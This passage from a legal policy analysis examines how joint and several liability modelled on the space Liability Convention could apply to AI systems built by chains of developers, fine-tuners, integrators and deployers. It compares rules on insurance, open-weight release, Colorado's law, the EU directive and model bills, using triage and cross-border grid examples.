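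Studies of waste sites provide the closest evidence on the risk of firms handing dangerous work to others. They cover businesses that choose their contractors, as AI developers do, and a large developer could set up a small company for risky fine-tuning more easily than a chemical firm could build a second plant. But a chemical spill is usually visible and investigators can identify the substance, while a patient may never learn that an AI model delayed their treatment.

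Any rule for dividing compensation among firms could have less effect on AI harms, because injured people may rarely win compensation. *The Challenges of Machine Learning and Their Economic Implications* argues that they will struggle to prove fault when nobody can explain a model's output, developers keep retraining it and it interacts with other software. Fewer claims would then succeed, and firms would have less reason to prevent harm. By contrast, many of the accidents that Carvell and colleagues studied were falls, for which people regularly sue.

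*The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* summarises the usual view that joint liability is better where one party can monitor the others, as a main contractor can, and proportionate liability is better where the parties act independently. By that test, joint liability suits developers that sell access through their own servers better than those that have published their models' weights.

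### Measuring how AI firms respond

None of these studies observed AI firms. The contract data described earlier show how often AI vendors cap their liability, but not whether a vendor with a low cap tests its product less, restricts access less or picks weaker partners.

Researchers could test the predictions using Colorado's ban on some indemnities, which takes effect in January 2027. They could collect contracts for hiring tools from before and after that date, both in Colorado and in states without such a ban. They could also collect contracts for products the law does not cover, such as stock-control software, to check for unrelated changes in Colorado. For each contract, they would record the price, the tests required before launch, the developer's power to cut off access, and the size and insurance of every firm that worked on the product.

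Economic theory gives competing predictions. If developers and deployers already bargain effectively over safety, as in Tsoy's model of AI providers and their customers, the ban should raise prices but leave testing unchanged. If they do not, developers should test more because they can no longer pass on the cost.

Contract terms are also easier to study than accidents. Researchers would need about 400 contracts in each group to detect an increase from 40 to 50 per cent in the share that require a test, or more if many came from the same vendor. They would need about 17,000 accidents in each group to detect a 3 per cent fall in accidents, similar to the one Carvell and colleagues found. Carvell and colleagues could detect so small a fall only because they had about 50,000 deaths a year to study.

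Such a study could miss the ban's effect if vendors changed their contracts nationwide instead of writing a separate version for Colorado. The law also imposes new duties at the same time, so researchers could not attribute every change to the ban. And because Colorado limited most joint liability in 1986, the study would reveal little about joint liability itself.

A modified version of the Strasbourg experiment could test that more directly. The richer partner could pay to inspect the poorer one, fund its precautions or replace it. If joint liability makes solvent firms supervise weak ones, richer partners should use those options more often under the joint rule, and the harm should fall. Researchers could recruit people who negotiate AI contracts for a living and vary the cost of inspection to reflect how much control developers keep over their models.

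## Applying the space rules to a layered AI system

Joint liability works best when there are few participants, they can inspect one another's work, and at least one of them can pay for the whole loss. States that launch a rocket together usually meet these conditions, but the makers of an AI system often do not. A legislator who borrows from the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* therefore has to adapt it. The table lists the main differences.

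| | Rocket launch | AI system | Space rule that the difference weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | One dated event | The system keeps changing after release | Liability depends on who took part in the launch |
| Identity | One registered object | Copies that others may run and alter | The register points to a responsible state |
| Money | States, which can raise taxes | Firms, which can go bankrupt | Whoever pays can recover the others' shares |
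| Participants | A few states that can negotiate beforehand | Sometimes thousands of firms that have never met | Each participant owes the whole loss |
| Injured parties | Foreigners | Often people in the maker's own country | A launching State's own nationals cannot claim |

### A new launch at each major change

Each rocket launch has a date and a short list of participants, even though launches are also becoming routine. Völkerrechtsblog's *129 words and the weight of worlds* reports one every 28 hours in 2025, and commercial providers now carry out 70 per cent of them. An AI firm, by contrast, may alter its product every week, and a later change can cause harm that nobody could have foreseen at the first release.

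A statute could treat each major change as a new launch with its own participants. Suppose the triage integrator replaces its fine-tuner in May, and delays cause 30 million in losses before the change and 70 million after it. The first fine-tuner would be jointly liable for only the 30 million. Under a literal copy of the space rule, that firm would remain liable for all 100 million because it took part in the original release.

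The statute would have to define a major change. The law Colorado passed in 2026 is a better starting point than the amount of computation. It requires developers to tell deployers about an update if they know, or should know, that the update is likely to affect the system's results in a way that matters for its intended use. Cosmetic changes and routine bug fixes do not count.

A new launch should not end liability for old flaws. If the base model sounded too certain at a January launch and still does at a June launch, its developer took part in both. Otherwise, a developer could escape liability whenever a customer released a new version.

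### A register of modifications

A satellite is in one place at a time and needs one entry in a register, but an AI model can run in thousands of places at once. *How to Count AIs*, an article on liability for AI agents, adds that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent is often several instances running on different models. A register of every copy would therefore be out of date within minutes.

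Registering products would be more practical. Each entry could name the current version, its intended use, the model it came from and every firm that modified it. A patient who knew only the name of the triage assistant could then find all four firms.

Firms may soon have to keep much of this information anyway. Colorado's law requires developers to keep version numbers and change logs for at least three years. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for American states by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, would make developers of the most capable models keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years. A court could draw conclusions against a developer that could not produce them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) also proposes detailed safety documentation, partly because secrecy makes it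 hard to establish who is liable. The public register would need only the chain of versions, and the test results could stay in the firms' files until a court asked for them.

The duty to register should apply only to products that firms deploy in medicine, hiring and other areas where mistakes do serious harm, because a criminal who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model will not register it and a hobbyist should not have to. The entries could go in the public database of high-risk systems that the EU AI Act provides for.

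### Compulsory insurance

The Convention does not require insurance and has no rule for a share of compensation that cannot be collected. These gaps are tolerable when every participant is a state, but a treaty or statute for AI firms needs both an insurance requirement and a rule for uncollectible shares.

Proposals for the largest losses draw mainly on the liability rules for nuclear power. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would make the developers of the most advanced models strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophic losses, up to a limit, and require them to insure. Only a handful of firms would need policies, and the limit would make the risk easier to insure. Losses above the limit would fall on the victims unless a government paid. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed this problem by requiring reactor operators to buy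 private cover of 50 to 65 million dollars, with the federal government providing further cover above that amount (Tran 2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*).

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another option, in which the other leading AI firms would share the part of a catastrophic loss that the responsible firm could not pay. If the loss were 10 billion and the firm could pay 4 billion, five rivals splitting the rest equally would each pay 1.2 billion. The firms would therefore have good reason to monitor one another, but they would need a right to inspect a competitor's work, which the competitor would resist. The scheme would not help the triage patients, because it covers only catastrophic losses and the fine-tuner's 16 million shortfall is too small to qualify.

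Insurance for ordinary products needs to cover even the smallest firms that help make them. Tran warns that insurance markets are much less developed in some countries than in others, so a strict insurance requirement could shut out local firms. A legislator could instead require a single policy for each product that covers every firm that worked on it, like the policies American launch operators already buy. The integrator would usually be the best firm to arrange it.

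### Joint liability within a contract chain

Article V of the Convention applies to states that "jointly launch" an object. Ten thousand firms that build on the same base model have not launched anything together. But each product has its own chain of contracts. In the triage case, the developer licensed its model to the fine-tuner, which supplied the integrator, which sold the assistant to the clinics. A statute could make the firms in that chain jointly liable and leave out the developer's other customers. Each firm in the chain agreed to deal with at least one of the others and could have asked that firm for proof of insurance.

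The chain of joint liability no longer includes the developer if it publishes its weights for anyone to download. If the triage developer did so and its fault share stayed at 40 per cent, it would owe only its own 40 million. The other three would be jointly liable for the remaining 60 million. The fine-tuner could pay only 4 million of that, so the integrator would bear 42 million and the deployer 14 million. The developer would pay 8 million less than if all four were jointly liable. The patients would still receive everything if the developer could pay, but they would lose 40 million if it was a university group with no money.

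This compromise protects researchers who share their work, but a rich company could publish its weights partly to avoid paying other parties' shares of the damages. The statute should keep such a company jointly liable for any product it hosts, helps to build or earns money from.

### People in the maker's own country

The exclusion of a launching State's own nationals is the space rule least suited to AI. Perry (2026) explains in *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before* that the states negotiating the space rules worried mostly about pieces of foreign, government-launched objects injuring people on their territory. A treaty built on that concern would provide no compensation to an American injured by an American chatbot.

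A treaty could require each state to give its own residents at least as much compensation as it owes foreigners. It would be simpler for each legislature to write the useful parts of the space rules into domestic law and leave cross-border claims to the treaty.

### Proposals for an AI liability treaty

No draft treaty published since 2023 appears to take the Liability Convention as its model. The closest proposal is *Making AI Labs Accountable*, an application on the grant-funding website Manifund for $28,000 to begin a year-long study. The applicant, a lawyer who advises companies on the EU AI Act, wants to adapt space liability law, compulsory insurance and audit rights to the leading AI developers.

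The application calls the two fields "structurally isomorphic" because private firms in both can harm people around the world who have no say in the rules, and because no state has clear jurisdiction. The first reason is sound, but the second is doubtful. A rocket takes off from a known place, usually under a state's licence, and an AI developer has offices in a country whose courts can order it to pay. The serious difficulty in both fields is that people harmed abroad may be unable to afford a lawsuit in the country where the rocket was launched or the developer is based.

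Other treaty proposals focus on preventing harm. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by the campaign group PauseAI for an international safety agency, Tolga Bilge's plan for a safety commission, and a UN treaty proposed by Miotti and Wasil that would prohibit dangerous AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists precedents that such proposals use, including the UN's civil aviation body, its climate panel, the CERN physics laboratory and arms control treaties, none of which exists mainly to provide compensation.

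The Council of Europe's AI convention comes closer, because it requires remedies for violations of human rights. But *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) notes that the convention applies largely to public authorities and to private bodies acting for them. A state could comply without deciding how a developer and a clinic should share a loss.

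Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a framework convention with a wide scope that would impose specific duties only where states already agree. EU governments' reluctance over the withdrawn AI Liability Directive showed that states do not yet agree on liability. They could add a liability protocol later, but the one adopted in 1999 for the Basel Convention on hazardous waste has not taken effect because too few states have ratified it. Tran deliberately proposes no specific institution because of the political and economic obstacles to a binding agreement.

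The Future of Life Institute's American model bill on product liability contains a domestic version of Article V. Any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm (one close enough to count in law) would be jointly and severally liable, with a right of contribution against the others. Courts would set each firm's share by considering its part in causing the harm and the defect, its access to information about the risks, and how close its actions were to the harm.

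However, the bill makes each firm jointly liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause. A developer could argue that this wording limits its liability to its own causal share, which would turn joint liability into several liability. Deleting "to the extent" would remove that argument.

The organisation's second bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), takes the opposite approach and would make leading developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. According to the institute's summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026), only they would be liable, not start-ups, deployers or users. Nuclear law channels liability in the same way. Channelling makes sense for losses that no clinic or small integrator could pay, but it would remove the deployer's liability in the cases where careless deployment did the most damage.

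### Arguments for borrowing the space rules

The best reason to apply the space rules' joint liability to AI is that it helps the injured party recover full compensation. The Future of Life Institute argues that only leading developers have access to the design choices and test results that determine whether a model is safe, yet they use contracts to shift liability to firms that can hardly test the model. Joint liability lets the injured party claim directly from the developer.

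Some writers also want strict liability for AI, which space law already imposes for damage on the ground. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* says courts should treat creating powerful, poorly understood AI systems as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite. Ramakrishnan instead defends negligence law, with qualifications, for developers of general models, calling it the common law's most flexible cause of action. Flexibility is useful when nobody yet knows what good practice is, but it does not help a patient injured by a careful developer's model.

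Joint liability also gives participants a reason to agree on shares early, since any of them may have to pay first. This works less well between a large developer and a small integrator, because the agreement will be the developer's standard terms. The Future of Life Institute's bill would therefore void any promise by a firm in the chain to indemnify a leading developer for liability under the bill. If that ban applied to the triage case, the integrator's promise of 10 million would be void, and the developer would bear its full 48 million. The space treaty has no such ban. The ban is justified when one side writes the terms, but it is harder to defend between companies of similar size.

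Finally, space law gives states a reason to supervise their companies by making the states pay for damage the companies cause. Under the same rule for AI, taxpayers would bear the risk of private companies' activities, as they do under the American launch guarantee. Tran reports that few scholars support schemes that governments fully underwrite, except where a government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. A state could use licence conditions to recover the money from the company, but only if the company was still solvent.

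The countries with the largest AI developers would owe the most under such a treaty, so they may refuse to sign. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the space rules even though they launched nearly everything at the time, perhaps because each could also be hit by the other's debris. For an AI treaty, the United States and China would likewise each have to fear the other's systems enough to accept liability for their own.

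### Arguments against

Williams and colleagues point out that regulation can burden smaller firms disproportionately. Small builders have the most to lose from joint liability, which could bankrupt a fine-tuner that bore 5 per cent of the fault. Limiting liability to the contract chain and requiring one policy per product would remove much of that danger. The Future of Life Institute's bill also excludes anyone whose contribution was too remote for a reasonable judge or jury to consider it a proximate cause, but this does not protect a firm that played a small part in the harm.

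The bill's effect on open release is a more serious objection. A developer stops counting as the manufacturer if someone else substantially alters the model and the alteration causes the harm. But changes the developer should have known its release would enable do not count as substantial. Anyone with the weights can cheaply remove safety training, so the developer of an open model could almost never use the exception for that kind of change.

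Supporters can reply that a developer who cannot recall a dangerous model should think hard before publishing it. This argument is persuasive for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, but much less persuasive for a small one that summarises documents. A legislator could keep the strict version for models that failed an agreed safety test before release, and hold other open developers liable only for flaws already in the model.

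No tribunal has ever applied Article V, so its use in one state's claim against another is untested, and critics can also object on that ground. But domestic courts have applied joint liability for generations, so a statute that copied the rule would not be an experiment in the same way.

An article in Lawfare argues that if lawmakers had to choose between administrative regulation and injury law to govern the most advanced AI, they should probably choose regulation, though they can use both.

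### The triage assistant under three sets of rules

Tran gives an example close to the triage case. A firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open model, and the chatbot gives users wrong health information. The local firm's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. If the space rules applied literally, the users' government could claim the whole loss from the United States.

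However, that government might also count as a launching State because a local firm deployed the chatbot. The United States could then argue that the patients had no protection because they were nationals of a launching State, the same difficulty the Otero family faced in Florida. The comparison below therefore uses a domestic statute that borrows the space rules without the nationality exclusion. The statute makes all four triage firms strictly, jointly and severally liable, and divides the cost among them according to fault unless they agree otherwise.

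Suppose instead that the integrator sold the assistant for sorting requests for routine appointments, but the clinics used it for emergency calls. A court might then assign 60 million of the loss to the clinics, 20 million to the integrator, 16 million to the developer and 4 million to the fine-tuner, which has barely enough to pay its share.

| Rules | Do they cover delayed treatment? | Used as intended | Used outside its purpose |
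|---|---|---|---|
| Space-style statute | Yes | Patients can collect 100 million from any solvent firm | The same, but the clinics' final cost rises from 12 million to 60 million |
| Colorado's 2026 law | No, its liability section covers only discrimination | Under ordinary several liability, patients receive up to 84 million | Under ordinary several liability, patients receive up to 100 million |
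| EU directive | Yes, if a defective product injured the patients | Patients can collect 100 million from the integrator | The same if the use was reasonably foreseeable; otherwise they must sue the clinics under national law |

The space-style statute protects the patients best but can be harsh on the makers. If the clinics could pay only 10 million of their 60 million share, the developer and the integrator would have to cover the other 50 million in the ratio of their fault, four to five. The developer's cost would rise from 16 million to about 38 million because of a use it had no part in. A space-style statute for AI should therefore exempt a maker from liability for uses it could not reasonably have foreseen.

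In Colorado, the patients may recover more compensation after the misuse, because more of the fault falls on clinics that can pay. They would still have to prove a claim against each firm, and the makers could argue that nobody would have expected the clinics to use an appointment tool for emergencies.

Suppose instead that the harm was ethnic discrimination, so that Colorado's new section applied. If none of the three makers had intended, marketed or configured the assistant for emergencies, none would be liable under the section. The section does not specify who would then bear their 40 million, though an added sentence could settle this. A court could leave the makers out when it divided the fault, so that the clinics owed all 100 million, or it could assign the makers 40 per cent and let the patients collect only 60 million.

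Under the EU directive, the integrator's liability depends more on what uses it could have expected than on how it labelled the assistant. If it knew that overworked clinics were using the assistant for urgent calls, it could hardly argue that this use was unforeseeable. The clinics might also become liable as manufacturers if changing the assistant's purpose counted as a substantial modification.

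The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would probably cover the triage developer, even though training the base model took only 3 × 10²⁴ operations. One of the bill's tests requires more than 10²⁶ operations, but the other covers any general model that could cause death or serious injury if it ran without meaningful human control. The fine-tuner could argue that its version did only one narrow task, which the bill exempts in constrained settings. The court would have to decide whether to apply the bill to the base model or the tuned one.

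The developer could not claim the substantial-alteration exception if the clinics misused the system, because the clinics altered nothing. But the bill imposes joint liability only if the model is defective. If the only problem was the integrator's rule for when to call in a nurse, the patients might have to rely on other law. A statute for layered products should also cover defects in the finished product.

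### A joint AI project between two states

Suppose Spain and Norway fund an AI system that helps manage electricity networks. Spain hosts the computers, and a private Norwegian firm trains the model. The system sends a faulty instruction that causes a long blackout in Morocco, whose network is connected to Spain's by undersea cables. Deaths, injuries and damaged equipment account for 200 million of the loss, and closed businesses for 400 million.

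Without a treaty, Morocco must first show that Spain or Norway broke an international obligation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have a duty to deal with threats to life abroad that arise from their territory or under their jurisdiction, including threats from AI. Spain's data centre fits that description well. Norway could reply that it only provided money and a private firm did the training. Because the duty concerns threats to life, it would be less useful for claiming the cost of burnt-out transformers.

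States are not normally responsible for the conduct of private companies under general international law. *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space* considers whether Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty could make a software developer's state responsible for AI in space, but Article VI does not apply to electricity networks. Even when armed forces use AI, the state responsibility that Boutin examines in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* depends on a violation of international law, so Morocco might recover nothing.

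A joint-launch clause would settle much of this in advance. It could treat every state that agrees to fund, host, train or operate the system as a participant, and make the participants jointly and severally liable, without proof of fault, for damage to other states and their people. Morocco could then claim from Norway alone, and Norway could not avoid liability by citing the firm's private status or a side agreement with Spain.

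The words "agrees to" protect a state from liability when it didn't know its territory was being used. Suppose the Norwegian firm also rented servers in Iceland without telling Iceland's government. A clause that copied the space treaty's "territory or facility" wording would make Iceland liable for the whole loss.

Morocco would still have to prove that the system caused the blackout. Spain and Norway hold the logs, so the clause should require them to hand them over and let independent experts rerun the system. Morocco would also have to prove the amount of its loss. If the clause copied the space treaty's definition of damage, Morocco could claim the 200 million, but its claim for the 400 million in lost business would be doubtful. Spain and Norway could reduce their liability by proving that Morocco's network operator had been grossly negligent, for example by switching off its own protective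 equipment.

The case is harder if Morocco's network also ran on AI and the two systems interacted badly. This resembles a collision in orbit, where both sides operate a risky object and the space treaty requires proof of fault. Drafters could adopt a similar rule for AI, under which Morocco would have to prove fault to claim for damage to its own AI system, but not for the deaths of patients when the power failed.

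The clause would not by itself determine how Spain and Norway split the compensation. If Norway paid Morocco 200 million and investigators put three quarters of the fault on Spanish engineers who had ignored a warning, Norway should recover 150 million from Spain. The clause needs to make division by fault the default and include a duty to arbitrate.

Copies need a separate rule. If the project published its model and a company in Brazil altered it, Spain and Norway should be liable only for versions that they run or authorise and for flaws the model had at release.

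Article XXI of the space treaty requires states to consider rapid assistance when a space object causes large-scale danger and the injured state asks for help. For an AI project, this could become a firm duty to shut the system down and send engineers. Under Article XXII, an injured state must claim from an international organisation before claiming from its members. That rule would matter if Spain and Norway ran the project through a body like CERN, but it would only delay payment unless the body had its own money or insurance.
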